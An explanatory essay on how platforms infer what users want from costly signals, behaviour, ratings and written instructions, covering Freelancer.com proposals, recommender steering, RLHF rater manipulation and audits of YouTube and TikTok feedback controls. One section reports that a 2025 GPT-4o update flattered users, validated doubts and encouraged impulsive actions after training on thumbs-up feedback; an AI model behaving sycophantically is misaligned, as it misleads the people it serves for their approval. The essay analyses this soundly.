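Signals based on effort also depend on the task remaining hard. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) examined what happened when writing proposals stopped being hard on Freelancer.com, where people bid for small coding jobs by sending a short proposal. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click records to measure how long the applicant spent on the proposal.

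Before ChatGPT, applicants spent about a minute and a half on the average proposal. Those who spent longer wrote more tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. Tailoring a proposal better by one standard deviation improved an applicant's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $25.67, when bids ranged from $30 to $250.

In the sample from after March 2024, the same improvement was worth $14.85, and tailoring no longer predicted how well the job would go. Proposals written with the site's AI tool scored an average of 11.9 out of 18, compared with 5.2 for proposals in the earlier period. Among the AI-written proposals, the better-tailored ones took less time.

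Galdin and Silbert then used a model of the earlier market to simulate hiring without written signals. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The total benefit to workers and employers fell by only 1%, partly because workers no longer spent time on proposals. The signal had mainly affected who got the work, and the effort of producing it had offset much of its value to the market. The simulation is an extreme case, since employers in 2024 still gave tailored proposals some weight, but AI tools have improved a great deal since then.

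*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies a cover-letter tool that only some workers could use. Letters became more tailored, and the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%. The fall was immediate and larger for experienced employers, and employers turned to work histories instead. These data also come from Freelancer.com, so they don't show that the pattern holds elsewhere. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that AI help improved weaker applicants' letters the most, but mainly in standard passages that didn't win them interviews. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI valued good letters that people had written themselves more highly.

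A signal can still separate people after the effort behind it becomes less costly. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, an Empiricrafting discussion with the economist Bo Cowgill, argues that AI's effect on a signal depends on who benefits from the technology, and that under some conditions AI can reveal skill more sharply. This follows from Spence's conditions. If a task used to cost able people 1 and others 3, and AI reduces both costs to nearly nothing, the task can't separate the two groups. If AI reduces the costs to 0.1 and 2, a reward between those amounts still can.

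A software agent that presses buttons and completes tasks for the listener at work would remove any cost of effort. A free button would still work where imitators don't want its result, and the offer to drop adverts only during calm music would still work as long as people have to listen to the music. Skipping the singer would remain costly, because the listener gives up the song no matter who presses "skip". But an agent could play calm music to an empty room while its owner listens to the singer somewhere else, so the service would need evidence that a person was listening.

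Relying on history is less attractive here than it was for the employers, who could see which jobs a worker had finished. A listening history records minutes, which already misled the service about the singer.

### Choosing a cost, a delay or a free statement

Unlike a cost, a delay doesn't discourage people from requesting a change they want. Even an impatient listener has a reason to make a free request that takes effect three songs later. But a delay can filter out passing wishes if the service asks listeners to confirm their requests before it acts. Suppose an urge to hear the singer has an even chance of fading during each song. Only one in eight such requests will survive three songs, while a listener with a lasting preference will confirm theirs, having lost only 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 by waiting. A delay can't show whether a wish is wise, though, because a craving that lasts all afternoon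 will also pass the test.

A designer can work through these questions in order and stop at the first one that settles the matter.

1. Would people without the preference want what the signal brings? If they wouldn't, use a free statement.
2. Can the service tie the benefit to something that only the true type wants? If it can, a free statement is still enough.
3. Is the main worry that people will ask on impulse and regret it? Use a delay, and ask again before acting.
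4. Can the service check claims later? Combine the check with a small cost, and don't expect a larger one to sort people better.
5. Is there a cost that imitators won't pay and the true type will? Set it just above what the signal is worth to an imitator. Make sure that people feel it when they send the signal, that it varies less between people than their gains do, and that software can't pay it for them.
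6. If no cost meets those conditions, accept free statements but give each one limited weight. If the benefit is scarce, hold a lottery among the people who ask.

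## Inferring what users want from behaviour they have shaped

A service has to work out what users mean by any signal it offers them, and many users know that it learns from their behaviour. A listener who skips a singer at work may love her, and a viewer who never clicks on comedies may enjoy half of them. A service that assumes such behaviour shows what users like can do well for years, then badly misjudge them the first time it changes its algorithm.

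### How steering helps a service and spoils its data

Cen and colleagues (2023) model the interaction as a repeated game in which the platform declares its algorithm and each user responds with a complete plan of behaviour. The platform starts with a list of user models, each giving the probability that a certain kind of user would click on any item. After every response, it uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about which model fits. The user chooses the plan that gives them the best results once this belief has settled. In simple cases, the belief settles on the model closest to the user's behaviour, even if none of the models is right.

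Suppose the platform in their film example has 100 horror films and 100 comedies, and a viewer likes 75 of the horror films and 50 of the comedies. The viewer gains 1 by clicking on a film they like and loses 1 by clicking on one they dislike, while the platform gains 1 from any click. The platform can model the viewer as a horror fan, a comedy fan or someone who clicks on anything, and 4% of the time it recommends a film at random to keep learning.

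If a viewer clicks on one comedy, the algorithm permanently rules out that they are a horror fan. A naive viewer therefore gets an even mix of comedy and horror and clicks 62.5% of the time, while a strategic viewer who ignores every comedy gets mostly horror and clicks 73.5% of the time.

The platform gains as well, and with these payoffs it can never lose from a viewer acting strategically. A naive viewer clicks only on films they like, so the viewer and the platform earn the same amount. A strategic viewer earns at least that much, and the platform earns at least as much as the strategic viewer, because it benefits even from clicks on films the viewer dislikes. The argument doesn't apply to a music service that earns by the minute, which loses when a listener steers it towards calm music.

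Suppose the film service adds a filter against toxic content that also hides nearly all the horror films this viewer likes and the comedies they dislike. That leaves 25 bad horror films and 50 good comedies. The platform believes the viewer is a horror fan who clicks on three horror films in four, so it forecasts that the click rate will fall from 73.5% to 72%. In fact, the viewer will start clicking only on comedies, the platform will reclassify them as a comedy fan, and the click rate will rise to 99%. If the platform trusted its forecast, it would reject a filter that benefits both it and the viewer.

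Cen and colleagues prove that such forecasts can be almost as wrong as possible, even if the platform can model nearly any behaviour and changes its algorithm only slightly. They choose the user's tastes to produce the error, so the proof doesn't show how often such errors occur. If users are naive and the models are detailed enough, data from one algorithm do predict the results of another.

### Why a richer set of models can backfire

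A platform that notices the problem might add more user models. This can make things worse, because a viewer may be relying on the platform's crude categories.

Suppose another viewer likes 50 of the horror films and one comedy, and the platform expects a fan to click on 99% of the films in their genre. If the viewer skips that comedy, the platform classifies them as a horror fan, even though they click on horror less often than it expects. The viewer and the platform then each earn about 0.49 per recommendation. Now suppose engineers add a fourth model, of somebody who clicks on half of whatever they see. This model fits the viewer much better than the horror-fan model does, because a horror fan would rarely skip a horror film. The platform therefore goes back to recommending an even mix.

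| Platform's models | Viewer's best plan | Earnings of each side per recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The original three | Skip the one good comedy | 0.49 |
| The original three and the "clicks on half" model | Click on everything they like | 0.26 |

The viewer could still pass for a horror fan by clicking on about 85% of the horror films, but that would mean clicking on 35 films they dislike, which would reduce their payoff to about 0.15. So the viewer gives up steering, and the platform loses nearly half its clicks.

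The loss occurs because the richer set of models still doesn't include one that fits this viewer. If the platform could recognise someone who likes half its horror films and almost no comedies, the viewer could click honestly and get good recommendations. A platform can't easily tell in advance whether adding models will help or hurt. Cen and colleagues say that, by contrast, adding models never hurts when users are naive, but they assume this rather than derive it.

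### Algorithms that give users no reason to steer

Rather than try to undo the effects of steering, Cen and colleagues suggest giving users less reason to do it. They call an algorithm κ-trustworthy for a user if it meets two conditions:

- the user can do no better in the long run by being strategic than by being naive
- a naive user's long-run payoff is at least κ

The second condition is necessary because an algorithm can make steering pointless by ignoring everyone. A music service that always played the singer would give calm listeners no reason to skip her, and they would get 0.8 per song. A service that recognised when they were working and played calm music would give them 1. Both remove the incentive to steer, so only κ distinguishes them. A service can also be trustworthy for the singer's fans but not for other users.

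Users have reason to steer an algorithm when none of the platform's models fits them, when what they want depends on something the platform can't see, or when the algorithm overreacts to what they do. Some people reportedly keep two YouTube accounts, one for each mood, because the platform can't see which mood they're in.

One of the paper's two remedies is to offer several algorithms. A listener could choose a "focus" feed at work and the usual one in the evening, so the service wouldn't have to guess. The other remedy is an easy way to give feedback that the platform then uses, such as the disinterest button in Shirali's model or Meta's system for naming interests in words. Both remedies reduce what users gain by steering without making steering harder.

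These remedies help less when people have inconsistent preferences, because a listener can choose the wrong feed on impulse. Naive behaviour gives a platform reliable data about what people choose, which may not be what they value.

### Looking past engagement

Engagement can be a poor guide to value even when users always choose what is best for them. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) models a service that shows two items at a time, drawn from a popular type and a niche type, to users who pick whichever they value more. Suppose everyone gets a value of 1 from popular items, and one user in ten gets 3 from niche items. The service gets a click every time whether it shows two popular items or one of each, but the average value to users is 1 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. The paper recommends showing a mix early on, which lets people reveal their tastes without refusing anything.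 This would help the listener at work only if they could resist choosing the singer when she appeared beside the calm music.

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, deal with impulse by considering when people come back. They assume that a session people value keeps drawing them back for a long time, while the pull of a merely moreish session fades quickly. Their tool is a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later events. Seismologists use such models for aftershocks. Here the events are visits:

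rate of visits = base rate + sum over past visits of (A₁b₁e^(−b₁t) + A₂b₂e^(−b₂t))

For each past visit, t is the time since that visit. The visit triggers an expected A₁ further visits through impulse and A₂ through value. These effects fade at rates b₁ and b₂ respectively, and impulse fades faster (b₁ > b₂).

Suppose a session with the singer triggers 0.4 further visits through impulse, and this effect fades at a rate of 2 per day. A calm session also triggers 0.4 further visits, but through value, and its effect fades at 0.1 per day.

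| Session | Further visits in total | Within a day | After more than a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer | 0.4 | 0.35 | Almost none |
| Calm music | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

A service that measured success by whether people returned within a day would rate the singer nine times as highly. One that counted total returns would rate the two equally, because only the timing of the returns distinguishes them.

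To recommend items on this basis, the service describes each item by a list of numbers, as most recommenders do, and gives each user two corresponding lists, one for what hooks them and one for what they value. It chooses the lists that make the user's actual visit times most likely, then recommends items that match the second list. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, enough data determine the two parts uniquely. On synthetic data, the method recovered both parts, and recommendations based on estimated value served users much better than those based on engagement.

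The researchers, who worked at Meta, tested the method only on synthetic data that fit the assumption that value lasts longer than impulse. They exclude long-term addiction, which the method would count as value. The method would also undervalue anything that solves a problem permanently, such as a repair video that people need only once. Because it estimates each person separately, it needs a long record from each. People can also shape that record. Some of the Chinese interviewees, for instance, stayed away from an app for a while to influence what it showed them.

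### Combining choices with ratings

The recommender in *Recommendation and Temptation* separates an item's enrichment (its lasting value) from its temptation (its immediate pull) by comparing choices with ratings, which mix the two in different proportions. Suppose the weights are

choice score = 0.25 × enrichment + 0.75 × temptation

rating = 0.75 × enrichment + 0.25 × temptation

| | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating |
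|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singer | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Calm music | 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The listener chooses the singer and rates the two equally, so neither the choice nor the ratings alone favour calm music. But with these weights, enrichment equals (3 × rating − choice score)/2, which is 0.8 for the singer and 1 for calm music. The service can infer that the listener gets more from calm music because the listener rated it as highly as the singer even though it was less tempting. In practice the service also has to estimate the weights, which differ between users.

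Because the user may do something else instead of choosing the item, the recommender maximises

chance of choosing the item × its enrichment + chance of not choosing it × average enrichment of the alternatives

Suppose a demanding documentary is worth 10 and people choose it 10% of the time, while a popular science show is worth 6 and people choose it 80% of the time. If the alternative is online gambling, worth 2, the show is the better recommendation, with an expected value of 5.2 against 2.8. If the alternative is revising for an exam, worth 8, the documentary is better, at 8.2 against 6.4, mainly because most people will ignore it and go back to revising. The service can't observe what these alternatives are worth, so the paper proposes asking users in short surveys.

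Temptation also means that extra choices can do harm. In standard models, a user can ignore an additional recommendation. When users can be tempted, one very tempting item can draw them away from everything better on the page, so even showing varied items to learn their tastes can leave them worse off.

In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, this recommender gave users more enrichment than four simpler ones. When the alternatives off the platform were tempting but poor, recommending whatever users would click on did better than following their ratings, because it kept users away from something worse. The test with real film ratings is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers treated their model's estimates of users' values as the truth and measured the recommender's performance against them.

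### Why behaviour alone can't settle the matter

Each of these methods depends on an assumption about which behaviour reflects what a person values. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that some such assumption is unavoidable. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward, which describes what a person wants, and a planner, which describes how the person turns wants into actions, including any mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, and many different pairs of reward and planner can produce it.

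For a listener who always accepts the singer, the possible explanations include these:

- they prefer the singer and choose well
- they prefer calm music and give in to temptation
- they dislike the singer and reliably choose what they like least
- they want nothing in particular and act out of habit

More data of the same kind can't help, because all four explanations predict every choice equally well.

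Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit the data equally well, doesn't work for inferring what people want from their behaviour. Once someone has a complete description of a person's behaviour, they need only a few more lines to state that the person wants exactly what they do and gets it, or that the person wants the opposite and always fails. A realistic account, which separates human desires from human weaknesses, is likely to be longer, so a rule that favours simplicity tends to exclude it.

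The ratings example has the same ambiguity. Suppose people were more impulsive when rating than when choosing, so that the two sets of weights were swapped. The same choices and ratings would then imply an enrichment of 1.2 for the singer and 0.6 for calm music. The data can't rule this out, so *Recommendation and Temptation* does so by assuming that people reflect more when they rate than when they choose.

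The result still allows people to infer each other's wishes, as they do all the time with the help of shared beliefs about what a mistake looks like. A designer has to state such beliefs explicitly and consider when they would fail.

| Evidence | Assumption that links it to what people value | Case where the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | People choose what they value | A calm listener accepts the singer |
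| Return visits | Value draws people back for longer than impulse does | A lasting addiction |
| Choices and ratings | People reflect more when they rate than when they choose | A reader gives top marks to flattery |
| Costly signals | People weigh the cost against the benefit when they send one | An impulsive purchase |

A service that relies on a costly signal therefore assumes that the sender acted deliberately. Shirali's model builds in this assumption by letting only system 2 press the button. If the assumption is true, and the service knows the cost and how far ahead the sender plans, the signal puts a lower limit on how much the sender values the change. A cost makes accidental signals less likely, since few people complete a tedious task by mistake. But it can't rule out consistent mistakes. For example, people who wish they didn't smoke still pay for cigarettes. The assumption is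 most plausible when someone sends the signal before the temptation arises, such as by choosing the next day's music the evening before.

### When approval misled a chatbot

The same problem arises with chatbots, because their makers train them partly on what people say they like. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the company trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Companies can also use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below each answer, which take little time or effort to press.

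On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the model became noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI said that it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI explained in May that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It believed that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that this reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Results on the usual tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

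Suppose, for example, that someone describes a bad business plan, and the main reward gives 1 to a candid answer and 0.8 to a flattering one. Users give a thumbs-up to 60% of candid answers and 90% of flattering ones. If the company adds the thumbs-up rate to the reward with a weight of 0.5, the candid answer still wins, by 1.30 to 1.25. With a weight of 1, the flattering answer wins, by 1.7 to 1.6, even though users haven't changed their behaviour and the main reward is still higher for the candid answer.

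Thumbs-up ratings could mislead even when users weren't being strategic. Someone who presses thumbs-up because they enjoy praise is reacting honestly, but may prefer criticism on reflection. Requiring more effort to give a rating would therefore have had a limited benefit. If a rating had taken thirty seconds, the most delighted users might have been the most likely to give one. Asking users a week later whether the advice had been useful would have addressed the problem more directly, and OpenAI itself said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

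OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and it described the feedback as only a likely contributor, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of approval signals. It does show that a very large number of signals that take almost no effort to give can be consistent with each other and still misrepresent what users want.

### Raters who exaggerate

Raters may also have reasons to mislead. People disagree about how a chatbot should behave, and anyone who knows their ratings will shape it can try to pull it towards their own preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a company tries to maximise its raters' average satisfaction.

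In the simplest example, two raters care about different features of an answer, such as conciseness and friendliness. Style A scores 0.5 on both, while style B scores 0.75 on conciseness and 0 on friendliness. The first rater values only conciseness, but pretends to dislike friendliness as strongly as they like conciseness.

| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| True value to rater 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
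| True value to rater 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Value that rater 1 reports | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after the false report | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The company picks style B instead of style A, so rater 1 gains 0.25 and rater 2 loses 0.5. A similar lie defeats a method designed to satisfy the least satisfied rater.

Raters can exaggerate their preferences even though they only say which of two answers they prefer. The standard statistical model estimates the strength of a preference from its consistency. If one answer is worth 0.5 more to a rater than another on the model's scale, the model predicts that they will choose it 62% of the time. If it is worth 3 more, the prediction is 95%. A rater with a mild preference can therefore make it look strong by always choosing the answer they prefer, which takes no extra effort.

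A single rater who exaggerates can make a company choose a much worse style. Suppose each of 100 raters gets a value of 0.01 from style A and nothing from style B, while one other rater gets nothing from A and 0.01 from B. Style A's total value is 1, and style B's is 0.01. But if style B also has a lot of some feature that nobody cares about, such as an unusual layout, the rater who prefers B can claim to care about that feature enormously. This can make the company choose B, which gives that rater 0.01 but reduces the total value by 99%. The example requires the honest raters' preferences to be far weaker than the strongest the system allows. Kleine Buening and colleagues don't measure how often real raters exaggerate.

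### The price of preventing exaggeration

A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, do k times worse than the best choice, where k is the number of raters. They treat raters as voters in the proof. Gibbard and Satterthwaite showed that if a voting rule can produce three or more outcomes and nobody can manipulate it, it must always follow one fixed voter. Rules that use chance can also choose at random between rules of this kind and rules that only choose between two fixed options.

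Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite style, worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else. All ten have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each and so 9.9 in total. A method that follows one rater picks that rater's favourite, which gives the group a total of 1, about a tenth of what the shared second choice would give. More ratings wouldn't help, because the method would make the same choice even if it knew everyone's tastes exactly.

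To avoid this result, the researchers add an assumption and accept a small incentive to lie. Their method estimates the weight each rater gives each feature, then uses the median weight instead of the average. Suppose three raters give friendliness weights of 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1. The average is 0.13 and the median is 0.2. If the third rater claims −1, the average falls to −0.17, and a company using the average would train the chatbot to be less friendly, but the median stays at 0.2. The method also allows for uncertainty by choosing the behaviour that does best under the least favourable estimates consistent with the data.

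With this method, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons each rater makes, so four times as many comparisons halve it. If the number of raters doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep one part of the guaranteed limit on error from growing, so the total across all raters rises eightfold.

The additional assumption is that the company can adjust every feature independently. It could then make answers as concise and as friendly as it liked, without having to choose between styles A and B. In practice, features often conflict, and the guarantee doesn't apply when they do. For example, an answer can't be both very short and very thorough.

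Medians also don't reflect how strongly people feel. Suppose 60% of raters slightly dislike step-by-step explanations, with a weight of −0.1, and 40% badly need them, with a weight of 0.9. The average weight is 0.3, so including the explanations gives the greatest total benefit, but the median is −0.1, so the chatbot drops them. Kleine Buening and colleagues claim that the median approaches the average as the number of raters grows, which would make this loss disappear. That is true if preferences are spread symmetrically, but they overlook lopsided cases like this one, where the loss remains however many raters join. A rater can't move the median by exaggerating, and for the same reason the median can't respond to a minority's intense and honest preference.

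Other researchers have proposed charging raters for their influence. In the two-rater example, the company could charge rater 1 for whatever rater 2 loses because of rater 1's report. The false report would then cost 0.5 to gain 0.25, while an honest report would cost nothing. Such a charge keeps information about how strongly people feel, because those who care most will pay most. But it favours richer raters, and a company probably couldn't charge its users for pressing thumbs-up.

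## Auditing whether a platform acts on the signals it offers

A platform can offer its users a button or a text box and then give almost no weight to what they enter. Users can't easily detect this. A listener who presses "not interested" when a singer comes on, and then hears less of her, doesn't know what the service would have played without the press. To learn whether the button works, an auditor needs to compare that account with an otherwise identical one on which nobody presses it.

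### Real volunteers and test accounts

Outside auditors can make this comparison by recruiting volunteers and recording what the platform recommends to them, or by creating test accounts run by software.

Volunteers' accounts show how much a control helps people in everyday use, because volunteers have real histories and dislikes. But volunteers all behave differently, so an auditor needs a lot of them, and those who join such a study may be less happy with their recommendations than most users. Test accounts can share one history and follow one script, which makes the effect of a single signal much easier to isolate. However, real people don't behave like scripts, and a platform may ignore activity from accounts it suspects are automated.

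Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) is probably the largest experiment on YouTube by independent researchers. It used data from 22,722 volunteers, who installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting videos. Each volunteer's group determined which of YouTube's own feedback signals the button sent, and in the control group it sent none. The researchers then counted how many later recommendations resembled the rejected videos.

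"Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these unwanted recommendations, but "Not interested" prevented only 11%. An 11% reduction is hard to notice without a control group, which may be why people in the accompanying survey of 2,757 felt the controls changed nothing.

YouTube objected that its controls aren't meant to filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. That is a fair criticism of the measure, since someone who rejects one video about a war may still want others. The channel button also promises only to remove one channel, but the study counted similar videos from other channels against it. Still, YouTube's objection means that it offered no simple way to reject a subject, which the listener at work would need.

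### The TikTok audit of 2026

*When 'For You' Isn't For You*, by a team at Northeastern University, used test accounts to study TikTok's main feed. The team ran the mobile app on simulated Android phones and chose three topics: cooking, fitness and sports betting. ChatGPT used the text attached to each video to judge whether the video was on topic. It rarely labeled an off-topic video as on topic, but it missed about a fifth of the cooking videos.

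Each run began by giving an account an interest in one topic. The account searched for the topic, watched 25 of the results, then scrolled through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on topic and skipping the rest within two seconds. The topic came to fill 44.5% of the feed on cooking accounts, 44.5% on sports betting accounts and 38% on fitness accounts. On accounts that skipped everything, cooking made up 8.5% of the feed and the other two topics 1.5% each.

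The team then copied the trained account by recording what the app had reported to TikTok about each video in the feed and sending the same reports from new accounts. In a check, four copies received about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than untrained accounts. An auditor can therefore start several accounts from the same history and continue each one differently.

The first test did this for cooking, with two accounts for each treatment and 200 videos per account.

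| What the accounts did with cooking videos | Cooking videos in the feed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% | – |
| Skipped them | 16% | 47.5% |
| Pressed "Not interested" | 4.75% | 84.4% |

The button reduced cooking content to a level statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no history. Skipping roughly halved it, but that still left nearly twice the normal amount.

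The main experiment repeated the comparison five times for each topic. The button worked significantly better than skipping in 10 of the 15 runs and about equally well in the other five. The accounts that used the button watched each on-topic video before pressing it, so the press outweighed behaviour that TikTok normally treats as a sign of interest. TikTok makes the button hard to find, since users have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video to reach it.

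Next, the team tested whether the topic would come back. Over another 200 videos, one account for each signal kept rejecting the topic while its twin went back to watching it. They counted a "relapse" if the twin received significantly more videos on the topic.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
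| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

These accounts stopped sending the signal and also started watching the topic again, so the experiment doesn't show whether a "Not interested" wears off by itself. A person who returns to cooking videos may have changed their mind, in which case TikTok is right to supply more. But someone who is trying to give up sports betting and watches one clip in a weak moment needs TikTok to show them less betting content.

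The button may have led to fewer relapses partly because it left fewer videos on the topic to watch. The test for a relapse was also strict. If one account received 10 videos on the topic out of 200, its twin needed at least 25 to count as a relapse, so even a doubling would not have counted. But the test treats each video as an independent draw, although one recommendation affects the next, so chance differences are more likely to look significant.

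The team cautions that the results may not carry over to real users. The accounts never liked, shared or commented on anything, didn't take up a new interest to replace the old one, and rejected the topic more persistently than most users would. People who complain that "Not interested" doesn't work could still be right, because a statistically clear reduction can be smaller than they hoped for.

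### How quickly audits go out of date

An audit describes a platform at one moment. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce earlier audits of TikTok, one of them more than three years old. The work took about nine person-months, partly because the site had changed so much that they had to rewrite the software. The older audit had found that following an account influenced the feed most. In early 2025, watching videos had the most influence, which grew the longer an account watched.

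Mosnar and colleagues also used the right that European law gives users to request the data TikTok held on their test accounts. The records suggested that TikTok's recommender hadn't always counted the accounts' likes and follows. On the website, following didn't seem to work even for ordinary users. So when an audit finds that a signal has no effect, the reason may be that the platform never registered it.

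The choice of measure could also completely change the findings. But when the team repeated some tests within a short time, the results agreed, so random variation doesn't explain the failure to reproduce older results. The Northeastern audit used the app instead of the website, and the large effects it found show that TikTok registered its presses. Its percentages may still be out of date within a year or two.

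### Instructions in plain language

Some platforms now let users describe in writing what they want to see. On 13 October 2026, Facebook launched Your Algorithm, a feature that lets users edit in words the interests it has inferred for them. It resembles the Instagram system that Guo and colleagues describe. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов reports in *Facebook надає користувачам більше контролю над своїм алгоритмом* (2026) that Facebook may also ask follow-up questions about what someone liked or disliked. Instagram introduced the feature for its short videos in December 2025 and extended it to its main feed and Explore page in June 2026.

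Meta says that an instruction can change Facebook's recommendations within the same session, but that it combines instructions with what it has already learned from the user's behaviour. According to *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026), a newly added interest gets extra weight for a limited period.

Whether a temporary boost is enough depends on why the service had been misjudging the user. Suppose a music service ranks songs by predicted listening minutes and multiplies the score of anything the listener has asked for. One singer's songs score 10 and the calm music the listener asked for scores 5, so calm music ranks first only if the multiplier is above 2. If the multiplier starts at 3 and the part above 1 halves every week, calm music leads for one week, and then the singer returns to the top. Each calm session that week lasts the five minutes the service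 predicted, so the service learns nothing that would change its ranking.

A temporary boost can correct a wrong forecast of behaviour. If someone asks for jazz and the service wrongly expects them to leave after two minutes, the boost gives them a chance to stay for twelve. The service then raises its estimate, and jazz no longer needs the boost. A temporary boost can't help a calm listener whose behaviour the service already forecasts correctly but who wants something else.

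In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026) asks what should happen when a person's instruction conflicts with what they do afterwards. In his example, someone spends two weeks reading about an illness because a friend may have it. The friend turns out to be fine, but the feed keeps showing articles about the illness. If the reader asks the platform to stop and then opens one more article, the platform has to decide whether to act on the request or the click.

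Trattner argues that an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated time unless the user deliberately changes it, while a softer "show less" can adapt to behaviour. He also wants platforms to let people suspend one inferred interest without losing the rest, and to explain what they will show instead. Resetting the whole feed doesn't solve the problem, because the platform starts learning from behaviour again and may rebuild the interest the user rejected.

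People may change their minds without returning to their settings, and a platform that ignores their behaviour could then annoy them. Putting an end date on the instruction deals with much of this problem. The platform could also give more weight to someone searching for the singer than to someone listening when the service plays her, since the listener may only be giving in, which the instruction was meant to prevent.

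Requests for more of something should follow a different rule. If a listener asks for opera and skips every aria, continuing to recommend opera wastes their time. Trattner's proposal is therefore strongest for removals, where the platform only has to leave something out to keep its promise.

Platforms often don't say how much a control does or for how long. In *Facebook Reels AI system*, Meta tells users that hiding a short video helps show them "fewer similar reels". That would be true even if the number fell by only 1% for a day. European law requires platforms to explain how users can influence recommendations. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors go further and recommend that feedback have swift, direct and lasting effects, but they are voluntary.

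### Measuring how well recommenders follow instructions

Researchers can measure the effect of written instructions more precisely on recommenders they run themselves. In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write a short paragraph describing each film viewer's tastes from their past ratings. They then added a sentence saying the viewer wanted more or less of something, and had the model score 100 films, half of which contained it.

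The researchers measured the chance that a film with the feature ranks above a film without it. The table shows the average change in this chance, in percentage points. For the last column, they also told the model which films had the feature.

| Instruction | Film title and description only | With the feature labelled |
|---|---|---|
| More of a genre | +11 | +17 |
| Less of a genre | −7 | −15 |
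| More of a sensitive subject | +3 | +12 |
| Less of a sensitive subject | −2 | −17 |

The least effective instruction was a request to avoid films in which a dog dies, which moved those films down by only about 0.1 points, though people may have strong reasons to make it. The gap between the columns suggests that the model mostly interpreted the request correctly but lacked information about which films it applied to. It was a small model from 2024, and current models can recall far more facts about films, so the first column probably understates what a platform could achieve today.

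The researchers also tried a faster method, which ranks films by how closely their descriptions resemble the viewer's profile. When they asked this system for less of something, it recommended more of it, by almost 5 points. This happens because mentioning horror, even to reject it, makes a profile more similar to the description of a horror film. An auditor who tested only requests for "more" would miss this failure.

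Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Steer the Black-Box?*, tested whether AI agents could steer simulated recommenders by clicks alone. The agents tried to get as many items as possible from a target group recommended to them. In the longest test, the best method levelled off at about 55% of the items. In a shorter test with films, the agents reached 20% of war films but only 7% of film noir, a genre with just 44 titles.

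Users don't need to see every item of a kind, so 55% might be plenty for someone who wants calm music. The results for rare items are more worrying. People can't click on something the recommender never offers, but they can ask for it in words.

Written requests also take effort. *Bonsai* (2025) describes a system from Princeton that builds social media feeds from users' written goals. Participants could express nuanced preferences, but the feeds took more work to set up, and some people struggled with it. Participants also came to expect the content to match what they had written. Users have to work out what to ask for, and that effort is worthwhile only if the platform keeps following the instruction. *SteerEval* doesn't test how long an instruction stays in effect.

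### A recommender that learned from a sleep campaign

Recommenders can also respond strongly to behaviour that nobody intended as a signal. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes a campaign by one of China's largest short-video platforms to get people to put down their phones and sleep. The platform had 28 celebrities record friendly reminders that it was late. For a week in spring 2022, it made these clips more likely to appear between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen tenth of its users. The boost ended for each user once one clip had appeared.

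The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, against 2% of the second. Night-time use in the first group was 14.75% higher during the campaign and still 3.6% higher eight weeks after it ended. In those eight weeks, the platform also gave gaming videos a 3.9% larger share of the first group's feeds than of other users' feeds, and videos about books a 2.4% smaller share.

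The researchers' explanation is that the platform had been showing some users too little celebrity content to discover that they liked it. In their account, the campaign showed these users a celebrity, they watched, and the recommender corrected its estimates.

That may be right about what people will watch, but they may not have wanted to be awake at three in the morning. If they would rather have slept, the recommender's inference from its data was wrong, as the music service's is with the singer. The experiment measured use, so it can't show which they preferred.

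The recommender's role is also less certain than the effect itself. The changes outlasted the boost and were largest for topics popular with people who already watched celebrity videos, which suggests the recommender contributed. But people who stay up late for a week may keep the habit, and they may watch different things at night. This could produce some of the same pattern even if the recommender had learned nothing from the campaign.

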